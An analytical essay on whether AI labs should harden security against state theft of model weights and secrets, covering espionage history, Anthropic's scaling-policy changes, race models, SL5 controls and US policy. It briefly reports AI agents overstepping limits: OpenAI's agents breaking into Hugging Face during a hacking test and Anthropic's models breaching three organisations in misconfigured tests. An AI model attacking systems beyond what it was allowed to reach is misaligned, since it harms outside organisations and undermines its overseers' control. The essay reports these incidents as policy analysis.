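| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3x |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25x |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5x |
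| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5x |

After the theft, DeepCent almost catches up. But by August it is progressing at only about half of OpenBrain's pace, which the story attributes mainly to a lack of compute. DeepCent has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. OpenBrain has also built better models that China failed to steal. By December, American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40 per cent, which accounts for part of the difference that month.

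Months of lead are a poor measure of what this kind of theft is worth, because the pace of research changes. China's lag falls from about six months before the theft to two months in August, but research is so fast by then that two months contain roughly 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress. Six months at the end of 2026 contained about a year's worth, so China is further behind in ability in August than it was before the theft.

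An automated researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. In the story, 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2, match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, partly because the extra labour can't replace compute. By June, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run the AI researchers and 25 per cent for their experiments. A thief could probably run many copies of a stolen researcher, but they would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

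Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports that some sceptics think experiments limit research even more than the story assumes. If they are right, an automated researcher would speed up everyone's work less, and the country with more chips would keep its advantage. If good ideas matter more than experiments, a stolen automated researcher would be worth much more to a country with few chips. Nobody has settled which is true. The story assumes that the compute shortage would hold China back, so it only illustrates the argument. It is still telling that people so worried about theft expect the thief to fall behind again within six months.

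Aschenbrenner answers that China may not stay short of compute. He thinks it could build power stations and data centres faster than America, so matching America's models might be enough to win. He also thinks that if America's lead shrank to two months, it would have no room for safety work, even if China never caught up.

In July 2025, AI 2027 delayed its central estimate for the first fully automated programmer by about a year and a half. Dean's numbers are informed guesses, and he adjusted some of them after polling security specialists at workshops. In one poll, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of an American frontier model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most, and the poll didn't cover what the thief would gain.

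### What spies achieved in earlier races

The best-known comparison is with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one in August 1949, using a close copy of an American design that Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on. It took only a few spies; Dean assumes that about five of the 1,000 most important people on the American project were spies. A common estimate is that they saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The plans spared Soviet scientists many experiments and wrong turns, but the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took until four years after the first American test. Plutonium had much the same role as chips have in AI, since spies could not smuggle enough of it home.

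A more systematic study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), uses the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service. The service kept a database of everything its informants delivered, and the records from 1970 to 1989 survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The study used the keywords on 189,725 items to assign each one to an industry. It then tested whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

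The industries that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. To check whether spies had simply concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, Glitz and Meyersson looked at cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting, and found a slightly larger effect. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, as one would expect if espionage was the cause.

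The overall benefit to East Germany was modest. The 2017 paper estimated that its productivity gap with West Germany, 189 per cent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. The revised version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), found a larger effect. Without spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's. The effect was much greater in electronics, where the 2017 paper estimated that the gap would have been 562 per cent instead of 416. But after 20 years of stealing on this scale, East Germany was still far behind.

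Most of East Germany's benefit from espionage came from a small number of high-quality items, which fits the evidence that a few breakthroughs account for most progress in AI. Espionage also helped most in industries that were close to the West German level. That is bad news for America, because Chinese AI labs are much closer to the frontier than East German industry ever was, and would understand what they had stolen. Countries that are far behind often don't understand what they steal. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) describes how Soviet industrial espionage frequently ended in technical dead ends.

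East Germany's espionage reduced its own research, as measured by patents. A country that can steal research has less reason to train researchers. If China relied on stolen methods in the same way, it might stay close behind America for years but find it harder to overtake. But China's economy is very different from East Germany's, and several Chinese AI companies compete with one another and do a lot of original research.

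### Why stolen plans don't make a fighter jet

The best argument that America worries too much about theft comes from military technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that copying has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite years of espionage and reverse engineering. In their view, the plans leave out much of the knowledge needed to make a modern weapon work, and a country has to build up the necessary industry and experience itself.

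The F-35 fighter shows both the value and the limits of stolen designs. According to the Palisade talk, America spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and China stole many of the designs by breaking into its less secure suppliers. China then built a similar-looking plane, but The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reported that China still lagged in stealth, engines and aviation software. A fighter with one engine can't tolerate even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure, and a factory can't learn how to reach that standard from a drawing of the engine.

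Software has similar problems. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli mention an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. A modern fighter has millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects, any of which might ground the aircraft or ruin a mission. Engineers have to find them through long testing.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to weights. A copied weight file is identical to the original and performs the same on suitable chips, so the thief doesn't have to manufacture anything or rediscover how the parts fit together. Stealing a model is more like stealing an aircraft than stealing its plans, except that the victim keeps the original and the thief can make as many copies as it wants. The thief still needs chips to run the model and people who can operate it. Chinese developers already run very large models of their own, so at least the operators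 would be easy to find. The objection does apply when China wants to build the next model, because having one model's weights doesn't teach anyone how to design a better one.

Algorithmic secrets are closer to aircraft plans. A note about a new training method may leave out the data, the settings and the failed attempts from which its inventors learned how to use it. But some AI methods are much easier to copy than a jet engine. Aschenbrenner compares them to the secrets of trading firms. People at those firms told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. A Chinese lab could test such a tip on its own chips within days, without building a factory. Secrets that are this easy to copy would be worth nearly as much to a strong Chinese lab as to the American lab that lost them, while a method that depends on years of data and practice might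 be worth little.

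## Does racing keep lab security weak?

Racing is probably one reason lab security remains too weak to stop a capable state. Even a lab with no competitors would spend less on security than is best for the country, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Competition makes this worse because a lab that slows down for security loses customers to labs that don't. The clearest evidence is a change in Anthropic's policy. Until February 2026, the policy required the company to protect its most dangerous future models from theft by states. Anthropic now says it can't commit to that on its own.

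### Who pays and who benefits

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness calls weak lab security a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. A lab that alone accepted a 10 per cent slowdown to improve security would fall behind its competitors, most of which are also American. If every lab accepted the slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, and the United States would keep its secrets.

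Suppose, to use invented figures, that hardening a lab's security would cut the chance of a successful Chinese theft by 20 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion. Hardening is then worth $0.4 billion to the lab and $4.4 billion to the country, including the lab. If hardening would also delay the lab and lose it $1 billion of business to faster rivals, the lab won't do it.

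The lab ignores the $20 billion whether or not it has rivals, but the $1 billion exists only because of the race. Little of that $1 billion is a loss to the country, since the business mostly goes to other American companies. If all the labs hardened their security together and the cost to each fell to $0.3 billion, even a lab that cared only about its own profits would gain from it.

A lab might lose little money if China stole its model. Anthropic, for example, has no sales in China to lose. If Chinese military hackers used the model, the damage would fall on their targets, and no customers would leave if nobody discovered the theft. The lab would lose much more if the thief published the weights or sold cheap access to the model around the world.

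A lab that improves its security alone also does less to protect the country than it would if other labs did the same. If three labs have equally good models and two of them improve their security, China can still steal from the third.

### When competition makes companies secretive

Competition doesn't always weaken security. The trading firms that Aschenbrenner compares with AI labs compete fiercely and still keep their methods secret. Anyone who stole from a trading firm would be a direct competitor, so the firm would bear nearly all the loss. AI labs have a similar reason to hide their methods from one another, which must also make those methods harder for Chinese intelligence to steal. But an American competitor won't threaten an engineer's relatives or tamper with server parts, so a lab that guards only against competitors will fall well short of the security it needs against a state.

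A race against a foreign enemy can also produce secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard begged Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, in case they helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. Fermi lost his temper, because secrecy went against the customs of science, but he gave in. The following year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check his result against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project. AI researchers also come from an open scientific culture, which may explain some of the loose talk at parties.

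Slowing the AI industry would not automatically make it secure, since states have broken into organisations that were not racing anyone, including American intelligence agencies.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best public test of the incentive argument, because the company has published each version with a list of changes. The table compares the May 2025 version with the February 2026 version.

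| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | Security against criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking (ASL-3) | The same or better |
| Future models that could greatly speed up AI research | At least enough security to stop state-level theft of weights | About SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry; Anthropic itself promises research projects on security and central monitoring of its AI development |
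| If security falls short | Pause training | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the state-level requirement as a minimum, and Anthropic expected that a higher standard might be necessary. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains industry-wide recommendations, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. If one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is very close to Aschenbrenner's argument, and it comes from a company that talks about security more than most.

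GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the change did not lower any protection Anthropic already had. The company dropped a promise about the future, and it has done some of the work it promised instead. In April 2026 it reported launching the "moonshot" research projects, which look for unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers.

Two earlier changes fit the incentive argument less well. In October 2024 Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation. American agencies say Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale by late that year. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard had previously excluded only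 highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic didn't blame competition for either change. It said that its less dangerous models could do little harm if somebody copied them, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk it was trying to prevent, which was mainly that amateurs would use the model to make weapons. The standard in the 2025 policy didn't cover spies working for a state, partly because the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This reasoning didn't consider the loss of an American lead. A company can therefore apply such a policy honestly and still leave its models open to state spies, the thieves who matter most to the security reply.

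### Was competition the reason?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gave his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most dangerous capability levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or giving security so much priority that it had the same effect. He thought such a slowdown might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry did the same, but he didn't believe it would.

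This is strong evidence for the incentive argument because it comes from someone who helped make the decision. Karnofsky also said that staff had been under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the dangerous thresholds, because under the old promise, declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to stop. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but a strict promise can evidently distort the judgements that are supposed to trigger it.

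But Karnofsky said the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws in the old policy. He worried, for example, that its focus on model weights had led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A company with no rivals could make the same kind of planning mistake. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition. Its tests couldn't show clearly how dangerous its models were, and part of the highest level of security doesn't exist yet. Anthropic couldn't put that part in place now even if its competitors showed restraint.

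Anthropic's other stated reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments put competitiveness first. The China objection is a large part of that climate. If Anthropic is right, people who oppose AI regulation in order to stay ahead of China have made it harder for labs to protect their models from China.

Karnofsky disagrees with Aschenbrenner that labs face a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would prefer that all showed restraint. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't expect a voluntary agreement. A law requiring every lab to strengthen its security wouldn't depend on the companies' support, and it would remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so. A law that only required labs to test their models for dangerous abilities would leave that disadvantage in place.

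Aschenbrenner's plan to race under tight security therefore also needs the government, as he says himself. He thinks only a government could protect the most advanced models from a determined China. Opponents of regulation who tell the labs to tighten security voluntarily are asking for something the best-documented lab has said it won't do alone.

### Does racing pay for security?

Labs need money to pay for good security, and racing brings it in. In 2025, Anthropic expected that its ASL-3 security standard would require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related work. It later found the cost of the standard reasonable, and it has since raised $65 billion in a single funding round. A slower company with fewer customers might not be able to afford the same protection.

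Money helps most with security that a lab can buy now. It helps less with protection against states, which needs new hardware and isolated data centres that take years to develop and build. Racing gives a lab more money for this work but less time to do it before its models become worth stealing. Karnofsky wrote that protecting weights from insiders with authorised access would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". A pledge can still improve security within those limits. He credits the old policy with a concerted company-wide effort to reach ASL-3, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's network.

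### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the late summer of 2026, two leading labs put security ahead of speed. OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased model Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These decisions contradict a simple version of the incentive argument, in which no lab ever accepts a delay.

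The steps followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests. OpenAI also showed some foresight, since it announced its pause after concluding that Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability already defined in its safety policy. But the company could have tightened its controls before July, and the timing suggests that the break-in prompted it to act.

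This is limited evidence about how the labs handle the risk of theft. They were responding to escaped AI agents rather than spies, although some of the same controls help against both. OpenAI's delays lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky was talking about years. Anthropic's 150 engineers were divided between three kinds of work, so the number who went to security is unclear. And because both companies had trouble at the same time, neither gave the other much of an advantage by slowing down. Nobody knows whether either would have done as much if its main rival had not slowed down.

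Labs that wait for an incident before improving security are poorly placed to stop spies. When a model attacks another company, the victim complains, but a careful thief leaves the lab's systems working normally, so the lab may never have the visible failure that would persuade it to change.

### Could better security make racing more attractive?

Better security could make both sides race harder. A country has more to gain from hurrying if its rival can't steal what it builds, because the winner then keeps the whole prize. A follower that can steal also has less reason to run its own race, as East Germany showed when it cut back its research. None of the well-known formal models of technology races tests this directly, but they help to show when it would be true.

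*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team settles on a level of safety that it has no reason to change, given what the others do.

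The next table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas, when each of two teams knows neither team's capability, only its own, or both.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody's | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak will take more safety risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut corners to stay ahead. Greater enmity between teams either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. A larger μ makes the race safer because ability then matters more than taking risks.

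"Information" in this model means knowledge of how capable the teams are. A spy's report that a rival is three months from finishing would count, but stealing the rival's weights would not. The result supports keeping this kind of information secret when enmity is high.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is:

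exp(*m k*ᵢ) / (exp(*m k*ᵢ) + exp(*m k*ⱼ))

As before, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose *k* is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. But unless the race is highly decisive, it is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. States that find they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein, who said that had he known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Better intelligence about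 the German program might have reduced the pressure to hurry.

They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, a description that fits most new AI models fairly well. A race towards an unknown method would depend more on luck. So secrecy about progress may reduce the danger in the present race and increase it in a later one.

### Adding theft to the models

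The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to cover theft, which changes who has the technology as well as who knows about it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, capped at 1. At that level, the follower would rather let the leader win than take safety risks to beat it.

Weak security shortens the lead, which lowers the leader's safety. But it also lets the follower copy the winner's AI afterwards. That makes losing less bad, which raises the leader's safety just as lower enmity would. Suppose the lead is 0.3 without theft, and enmity is 1 if the follower can't copy the winner's AI and 0.5 if it can. Strong security then gives a safety level of 0.3. If theft cuts the lead to 0.1, weak security gives 0.2, so strengthening security makes the race safer. If theft cuts the lead only to 0.2, weak security gives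 0.4, so strengthening security makes the race more dangerous.

Security can therefore intensify racing, but it does not always do so. It does when theft does little to shorten the lead and the loser expects to share in the winner's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines the advantage of winning in a way that is closer to the second condition. It uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is winner-takes-all, and counts spill-overs to other countries as part of the measure. Security that stopped those spill-overs would move a race towards 1.

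Other models differ on the value of a large lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Stolen weights could let it catch up sooner, so stronger lab security would reduce the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. If relations between America and China are hostile enough, a secure American lead might push China to take more risks. In *Information in risky technology races*, Trager and his co-authors warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

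Secrecy could also make it harder for labs to stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if, and only if, their rivals stop. When they can't reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up. A lab secured against spies would be harder for a foreign government to monitor, so a pause might need inspectors to gather the information that spies would otherwise have provided.

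Fear of theft doesn't seem to be slowing American labs. They already race at full speed with security that a state could probably break, so better security would do little to speed them up. A secure lead might even encourage caution. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a very powerful model until it has a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, but only while the company has a significant lead. If a Chinese lab stole such a model and could run it, that promise would lapse.

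## What would it take to keep a state attacker out, and what would it cost?

To have a good chance of stopping the most capable states, a lab would have to move its best model to a network with no internet connection, put that network in a guarded building, and run the model on chips more secure than any now on sale. The most detailed plan aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and slower research and lost staff might harm the country more than that expense. Aschenbrenner thinks keeping American secrets is worth a 10 per cent slowdown. He is right if China would otherwise steal a large share of them, but probably wrong if it would steal few.

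### Protecting the weights

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Lisa Thiergart co-leads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes 43 controls in ten families, which add to a catalogue of security measures that high-security organisations already use. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft covers only the measures that a lab must start on early, and the lab would need many others as well.

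| Protection | What the lab does | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Few, isolated copies | Keeps weights only in "Weight Enclaves", small separate networks that each sit in one building | Hacking over the internet, theft of a forgotten copy |
| Limits on outgoing data | Uses hardware to cap how much data can leave an enclave | Copying the file out over the network |
| Encryption in use | Buys chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip | Theft through a hacked server or a tapped cable |
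| Vetted staff | Checks people's backgrounds and monitors those with access | Planted, bribed or blackmailed employees |
| Two-person approval | Requires two authorised people for any sensitive operation on the weights | One rogue employee acting alone |
| Checked supply chain | Inspects parts and vets suppliers | Tampering before delivery |
| Guarded sites | Builds windowless, shielded rooms with alarms and double doors | Break-ins, and spying on signals that hardware gives off |

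Researchers could still query the model from a larger network around the enclave, also with no internet connection. But any program that used the weights directly would first need to be tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody could write code interactively inside the enclave. That would be a big change for researchers who study a model's inner workings, because their experiments need the weights.

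The limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the thief. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets one gigabyte a day out of the enclave, copying the model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and it would be obsolete long before then. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens limits of this kind. The limit works only if the model's normal output is much smaller than its weights.

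Encrypting a stored file is routine, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a hacker who controls the server may then be able to copy them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights internally and block the rest of the server from reading the memory that holds them. The chips should also encrypt everything they send one another and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide some of this, but they depend on the server's main processor to keep the memory separate, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks.

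The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Only staff at the highest level could enter a secure area without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. The company would repeat its background checks every 13 to 18 months. But a company can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant works for a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues think their scheme is the strongest a private company could manage, but don't know whether it is strong enough.

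The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Metal racks around the machines that hold the weights would cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). Every connection between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

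### Parts that take years

A lab could delete spare copies or introduce two-person approval fairly soon, but secure chips take much longer. Their security features take years to develop and must be in the design before it goes to the factory, so labs must tell chip companies what they need long before they buy. Secure buildings need specialised construction and inspection. Vetting requires investigators, legal advice and a way to monitor people after they are hired, which California and Illinois law may restrict.

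The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Labs could then put off most of the inconvenience until a model was dangerous enough to justify it. But six months is about as long as the American lead, and a state that learned of the decision would have a reason to steal the model before the protections were ready, as Chinese intelligence does in AI 2027.

Some of the necessary technology may not be ready by 2029. Labs need outside data to train their models, and nobody can yet reliably detect harmful material that attackers hide in it. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether any long-distance connection is safe from a capable state, so they would require labs to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They would let a company's own security chief certify its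 buildings, but they ask whether self-certification would mean much.

The biggest commercial drawback is that a lab couldn't sell online access to a model on such a network. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more doing research than serving customers. A lab today would have to keep its best model off the market or protect it less well. Keeping it off the market would also stop Chinese companies from distilling it.

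### Secrets in people's heads

Requiring two people to approve access to model weights would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied documents he was entitled to read. To protect research secrets, a lab has to limit what each employee knows.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect. A complicated training system may fill tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would struggle to memorise, but the main idea behind the transformer is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A secret is also harder to keep if many engineers need it for their work, or if outsiders can infer it from the finished model.

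They therefore recommend dividing research into compartments, so that each employee knows only part of it. The next table shows how this would work at the second through fifth of their security levels for research secrets.

| Level | How the lab divides its research | Some of the rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shares sensitive work informally with the teams that need it | Security training, formal procedures for leavers |
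| 3 | Sets up formal compartments with lists of who may enter | No personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Separates compartments with encryption | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | Lets nobody work in more than one top compartment | No remote work on protected secrets, travel restrictions, housing on site |

When employees have to take holidays, the colleagues who cover for them have a chance to notice something odd. A company's own AI assistants could leak secrets from one compartment to another if they had access to all its code.

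Compartments also make research harder, because researchers often get ideas by combining work from different fields. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were divided about the strictest rules. Both sides generally accepted that states were a serious threat and that the rules would have large drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified those drawbacks.

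A lab doesn't have to protect everything this strictly, since some methods are valuable for only a few weeks before competitors find them. It could also protect its weights to SL4 and most of its research to a lower level. That would be much easier for staff, but it would leave China with access to the methods Aschenbrenner most wants to protect.

### Is 90 per cent of full speed worth it?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares moving at 90 per cent of full speed with secrets kept to moving at full speed with everything stolen. That makes the choice easy, but the 10 per cent is a share of American progress rather than of the American lead.

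Suppose America makes one year's worth of progress each year, while China would make 0.8 years' worth without theft. The American lead then grows by 0.2 years, or 2.4 months, each year. If hardening slows American progress by 10 per cent, to 0.9 years' worth, the lead grows by only 0.1 years annually, half as much as before.

If China steals enough to match America's full speed, the lead stops growing, so hardening is better. But if theft gives China only half the boost it needs for that, China advances at 0.9 times America's speed and the lead still grows by 0.1 years annually, so hardening gains nothing.

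More generally, call the slowdown *h*, China's speed without theft *c*, and the share of the speed gap that theft would close *s*. Hardening makes the lead grow faster when:

*s* > *h* / (1 − *c*)

The next table shows the value of *s* at which hardening breaks even.

| China's speed without theft | 5% slowdown | 10% slowdown | 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
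| 0.9 | 50% | 100% | Never |

The faster China can advance without theft, the less sense it makes to slow down to prevent it. The table also covers only hardening that stops all theft. If hardening stopped only half, a 10 per cent slowdown would do no better than letting China steal everything, since America and China would both advance at 0.9.

These figures cover only the growth of America's lead, not the lead it already has. If the lead starts at seven months, after two years it would reach 9.4 months with hardening, or 11.8 months with neither hardening nor theft. If theft took away a fixed share of the whole lead, hardening would leave America with a larger lead whenever that share was above about 20 per cent. Counting the existing lead therefore strengthens Aschenbrenner's argument, especially over the first few years.

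An American slowdown might also slow China, by leaving Chinese companies less to copy, and it would then reduce America's lead by less. If China always moved at 80 per cent of American speed, a 10 per cent slowdown would leave America at 0.9 of its original speed and China at 0.72. America's lead would grow by 0.18 years annually instead of 0.2, so hardening would be worthwhile if theft would otherwise close more than 10 per cent of the speed gap.

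The actual numbers are unknown. China's average lag of about seven months since 2023 suggests that it has advanced about as fast as America, with help from any theft, distillation and published research. Hardening could be worthwhile if theft accounts for much of that speed. If it accounts for little, a 10 per cent slowdown would shrink America's lead by up to 1.2 months a year for little benefit, unless China slowed down too. The 10 per cent is also a guess, and Holden Karnofsky expected Anthropic to need something closer to a pause.

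A permanent 10 per cent slowdown is therefore hard to justify by the lead alone unless China gets a large part of its progress from theft. It would be easier to justify for a model that could automate AI research, because if China stole one, it could speed up all its later AI research. Preparing sites and chips in advance would cost money but slow research much less.

### Staff, outsiders and power

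The industry can afford this level of security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. That is far more than a state would spend on attacking one lab, but the largest labs can raise that much in a single funding round. Smaller labs couldn't afford such a site and might have to rent space from a larger company or the government.

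Losing researchers could be more serious. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, against 37 per cent in the United States. If the labs have a similar mix, losing a quarter of their Chinese researchers would mean losing nearly a tenth of their best people. Some would go to Chinese companies and take their knowledge with them.

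Strict security could easily end up excluding people by nationality, though it doesn't have to. An American company has trouble checking an applicant's past in China, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national, other than a permanent resident, as exporting it to that person's country. If the government put frontier AI research under export controls, a lab might need a licence before some of its employees could continue their work.

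Outside safety researchers would lose access too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what had gone wrong. In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that under a more secretive system, an intelligence agency with less expertise would do this work. Vetted outsiders could still work inside a secure site, but the government or the lab would choose them, and they might not be free to publish what they found.

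Secrecy would also give the government more power over AI. Leicht describes a recent executive order, EO 14409, under which the NSA would decide which models are a national security concern. The order also lets the government see frontier models before release, on a voluntary basis. He expects officials to turn this access into a power to delay releases, and notes that they plan to keep their list of frontier models classified. Congress and the public would then struggle to tell whether officials were guarding against a real danger or favouring one company. Harris and Harris, who support a secure national project, accept that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that such a project would need strong oversight.

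Leicht thinks more government control is inevitable, so he wants to share it out. He would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and have independent organisations test the models. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would require cleared staff and government-audited data centres only for the most dangerous models, and would place almost no rules on low-risk ones. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, still thinks AI labs need more secrecy.

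### What Washington has done

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised light regulation but asked defence, intelligence and other agencies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. Arnold thought a light-touch approach was inadequate, because secure sites take years to build while AI improves within months.

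Congress has mostly made AI law through its annual defence bill (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026). The 2026 bill became law in December 2025. One section requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NSA may publish the guidance or classify it. The duty falls on the NSA, so a lab that ignored the guidance would apparently not break this law.

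The idea resembles an earlier House bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (*H.R. 3919*). The bill would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for AI systems, including private ones, whose theft would gravely threaten national security. These systems would include models that match human experts at hacking or can improve themselves.

The next defence and intelligence bills could go further. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists autonomous weapons, government purchasing and rivals' AI abilities among the topics in drafts of the 2027 defence bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full Senate on 20 May 2026.

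Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is much more ambitious. Nevo wants the White House to lead a security programme lasting two or three years:

- The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to be dangerous.
- The government would then build and own full-scale SL5 data centres, which it would run in partnership with companies.
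- American intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers can't copy.
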